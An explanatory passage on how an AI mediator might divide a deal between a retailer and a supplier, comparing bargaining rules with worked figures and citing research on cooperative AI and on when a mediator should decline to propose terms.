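A mediator can also guarantee the supplier a floor and let bargaining power decide the rest. Suppose the floor is 25, about what the supplier needs to stay in business. A mild version splits the surplus as usual and intervenes only if the supplier would get less than 25. It changes neither case, because the supplier already gets 35 in case 1 and exactly 25 in case 2.

A stronger version first gives each side a floor of 25, then divides the remaining 50 according to the fallbacks. This has the same effect as counting the supplier's fallback as 25 instead of 10, so the proposals become 57.5/42.5 and 67.5/32.5. The retailer will accept as long as the floor and its own fallback add up to no more than 100, so in case 2 the floor can be as high as 40.

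Somebody has to choose the floor, and the floor can discourage the supplier from improving its position. The online shop would raise the supplier's fallback from 10 to 30. The supplier would then get 10 more if the mediator splits the surplus, but only 2.5 more with this floor. Since the shop costs 8, the supplier wouldn't build it under the floor.

The mediator also has to apply the floor reliably. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews experiments with bargaining models and concludes that training alone can't ensure fair proposals, so the system should enforce such limits every time it makes a proposal. This is easy when the proposal is a sum of money, but much harder when it is a long contract in which one clause can subtly cancel a benefit granted in another.

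Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a solution for bargaining in which some of the parties could form a coalition without the rest. Like Nash's formula, the solution subtracts each party's own fallback from its payoff, but it treats what a coalition could do only as a constraint on the agreement. A similar distinction accounts for the difference between 75 and 60 for the retailer in case 2.

### Mixing two rules

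Another compromise is to average the equal split and the Nash solution. If the Nash solution has weight *w*, the retailer gets

50 + *w*(*r* − *s*)/2,

where *r* and *s* are the retailer's and the supplier's fallbacks. With equal weights this is 57.5 in case 1 and 62.5 in case 2. People in the bargaining experiments behaved roughly as if they used such a mixture.

| Rule | Case 1 (retailer / supplier) | Case 2 (retailer / supplier) |
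|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 65 / 35 | 75 / 25 |
| Remove a threat that cost the supplier 20 | 55 / 45 | 65 / 35 |
| Give each side a floor of 25 first | 57.5 / 42.5 | 67.5 / 32.5 |
| Mix with equal weights | 57.5 / 42.5 | 62.5 / 37.5 |
| Equal division with the participation condition | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

A fixed weight doesn't always produce an acceptable deal. In case 2 the retailer refuses if *w* is below 0.4. If its fallback were 80, it would refuse if *w* were below 0.86. The mediator would therefore still have to check the participation condition.

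It is also unclear who should set the weight. In case 1, each increase of 0.1 moves $1,500 a year from the supplier to the retailer, so if the parties set the weight themselves, they would in effect be haggling over the price. A vendor could set it, but vendors want large firms as customers and might favor them. A trade body that represents both retailers and suppliers would be a better choice, as long as neither group dominates it.

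### Showing the parties two drafts

The mediator could show the parties two drafts, name the rule behind each, and let them choose. In case 1, it might present 50/50 as an equal division of the total and 65/35 as each side's fallback plus half the surplus. The supplier would then know that the retailer's extra 15 reflects its other brand, and could argue about whether that brand should count.

The retailer will prefer one draft and the supplier the other. They may well settle in the middle, at 57.5, so the mediator has a lot of influence through its choice of drafts. If the mediator had paired 65/35 with 55/45, the middle would have been 60. Naming the rule also lets the supplier work out the retailer's fallback, so both sides should agree to this in advance.

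Some evidence suggests that people can discuss rules in this way. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people in three groups of six negotiated over which measure of fairness a credit-rating system should use. Some votes ended in temporary deadlock. *EARN Fairness* recommends asking people to justify their choices briefly, and suggests combining all the chosen measures if a group can't agree. That would be a mixed rule, and someone would again have to set the weights.

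The labels must also be accurate. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), pairs of AI agents negotiated over scarce hospital resources for eight patients. One agent worked from texts on an ethical framework, such as Rawlsian justice or utilitarianism, while the other had no framework or a bias towards certain groups. The pairs sometimes reached fairer allocations than either agent proposed alone, but the agents with a framework didn't consistently follow it. Although the experiments used the older models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, a mediator should still calculate a draft from the named rule where it can, instead of asking a model to write something "Rawlsian".

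### Choosing the rule in advance

Two firms might agree on a rule more easily before they know which of them will be stronger, because neither can tell which rule would favour it. But a large retailer can usually guess whether it will be the stronger party. If it thinks it has an 80% chance of being the stronger party in case 2, it expects 65 from splitting the surplus and 56 from equal division with the participation condition. It will then bargain for splitting the surplus, just as it would have bargained over the money.

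The rule also affects when people want to settle. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, studies negotiations in which the fallbacks are still uncertain, and identifies a family of rules that includes the Nash and equal-gains solutions. When only money matters, these two solutions give each party the same average payoff whether the parties settle now or wait. Suppose the retailer's fallback next year is equally likely to be 40 or 60, and the supplier's is 10. If the parties wait and then split the surplus, the retailer gets 65 or 75, an average of 70. If they settle now, using the retailer's average fallback of 50, it also gets 70. Under equal division with the participation condition, the retailer gets 50 or 60 by waiting, an average of 55, but only 50 by settling now, so it would want to delay while the supplier would want to settle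 quickly.

An advance agreement is also of limited use if the parties can still refuse the proposal. A retailer that promised to accept equal division will be tempted to leave if its fallback turns out to be 60. The contract could require a party to pay the other a fee if it rejects a proposal that follows the agreed rule. Like the cost of switching brands, a fee of 12 would reduce the retailer's fallback to 48, which is enough to make it accept 50/50. But a larger fee makes the process more like arbitration.

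### When the parties disagree about the rule

People who want to be fair can still fail to agree because their ideas of fairness differ. If the retailer sincerely believes in splitting the surplus and the supplier in equal division, the retailer claims 65 of the 100 and the supplier claims 50. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that this can happen even when everyone's payoffs are known, for example if one side uses the Nash solution and the other uses Kalai–Smorodinsky.

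Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested the problem with simple AI agents. In one repeated game, two agents each choose between two options. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Three respectable rules recommend different outcomes here: maximizing the total favors the first option, equalizing the payoffs favors the second, and maximizing the product of the average payoffs favors tossing a coin between them, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5.

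The researchers trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then had them play each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, they usually cooperated. In games like the one above, agents that followed the same rule did slightly worse than agents trained together, and agents that followed different rules did much worse. In a more complicated game, some agents mistook the other agent's rule for cheating and punished that agent.

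Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. An agent that noticed its partner following a different rule picked again from its own set, and punished only real cheating. Cooperation broke down only when the two sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepted two rules ended up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepted only that one. These were small games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs, so negotiations in which the parties don't know each other's fallbacks would probably be harder.

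An AI mediator could use the same idea by privately asking each side which rules it would accept. If the retailer lists splitting the surplus and the equal mix, while the supplier lists equal division and the equal mix, the mediator proposes the equal mix, 57.5/42.5. But if the supplier lists all three rules and the retailer lists only splitting the surplus, the mediator proposes 65/35. Each side therefore has a reason to keep its list short, although shorter lists may not overlap.

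Other work is about limiting the damage when there is no common rule. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises a 2013 proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which each party has its own view of which outcomes are fair and tries to cooperate without letting others exploit it. One way is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time. If the supplier thinks 50/50 is fair and the retailer insists on 65, the supplier could accept slightly less than 40% of the time. The retailer would then average slightly less than 50 and would gain nothing by insisting. The supplier would average about 20 instead of the 35 it could have had by giving in, so this makes sense mainly for a firm that wants to discourage many future demands.

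A more recent approach is to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of something before learning that the other has done the same. They could agree beforehand to simulate the conflict that would follow and honour the simulated outcome instead of fighting. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes strategies for agents that can verify each other's code. If both agents use them, each gets at least as much as it would in its least preferred deal. In case 1, this would guarantee the retailer 40 and the supplier 10, even if their dispute would otherwise have become a ruinous price war.

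DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) prove in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that each agent prefers to use such a strategy if it holds certain beliefs about how the others will respond. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that people may demand more if they expect failure to do them little harm. Most firms also can't inspect each other's code.

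### A hybrid for larger groups

When there are many parties, the mediator can use the median to narrow the disagreement before applying Nash bargaining. *Bargaining Over Bias* proposes this protocol, called median-then-Nash, for groups that must decide how much disparity to allow in a fair AI system, how heavily to weigh harms, and how much accuracy to give up. In simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, the protocol reached agreement every time, while a rule requiring unanimity never did. The stakeholders' total satisfaction was 4.06 under the protocol, compared with 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone.

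That comparison favours the hybrid somewhat, because Nash's formula doesn't aim for the largest total. A total also doesn't show how the least satisfied stakeholders did. People can't move the median by making their positions more extreme, but a majority can set it. If 11 of the 20 want the same disparity limit, that limit is the median whatever the other nine want. The protocol is also of little use to two parties, since any figure between their positions is a median.

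### When should a mediator decline to propose terms?

Sometimes a deal is worth making only because one party has threatened the other. Suppose the retailer's other brand is worth 60 and the supplier could earn 45 on its own, but the retailer's threat has reduced the 45 to 10. Without the threat, the parties would have 105 between them apart and only 100 together. Splitting the apparent surplus of 30 equally would give the retailer 75 and the supplier 25, and any draft the mediator wrote would help the retailer profit from its threat. The mediator should decline to draft a deal and suggest that the supplier take the threat to a lawyer or regulator. But the supplier may prefer even 25 to being left with 10 while it waits for help, so this isn't a complete answer.

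A mediator should also hold back from proposing a single figure if it can't tell whether a threat caused a party's low fallback. In case 1 the answer moves the proposal by 10, and a single figure would hide that uncertainty. The mediator could ask for evidence or show both figures with the assumption behind each. If the parties have no acceptable rule in common, any single draft would apply a rule that one of them has rejected. If the costs fall on people outside the talks, such as those living downstream on a polluted river, no division between the two firms can make the deal fair to those people.

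An AI mediator that declines to propose terms can still continue the mediation by passing on offers, checking figures and helping a party find advice. It should explain the conditions under which it will decline at the start, before anyone has revealed a fallback. Otherwise the supplier could spend weeks in mediation, get no proposal and have less time to find another buyer.
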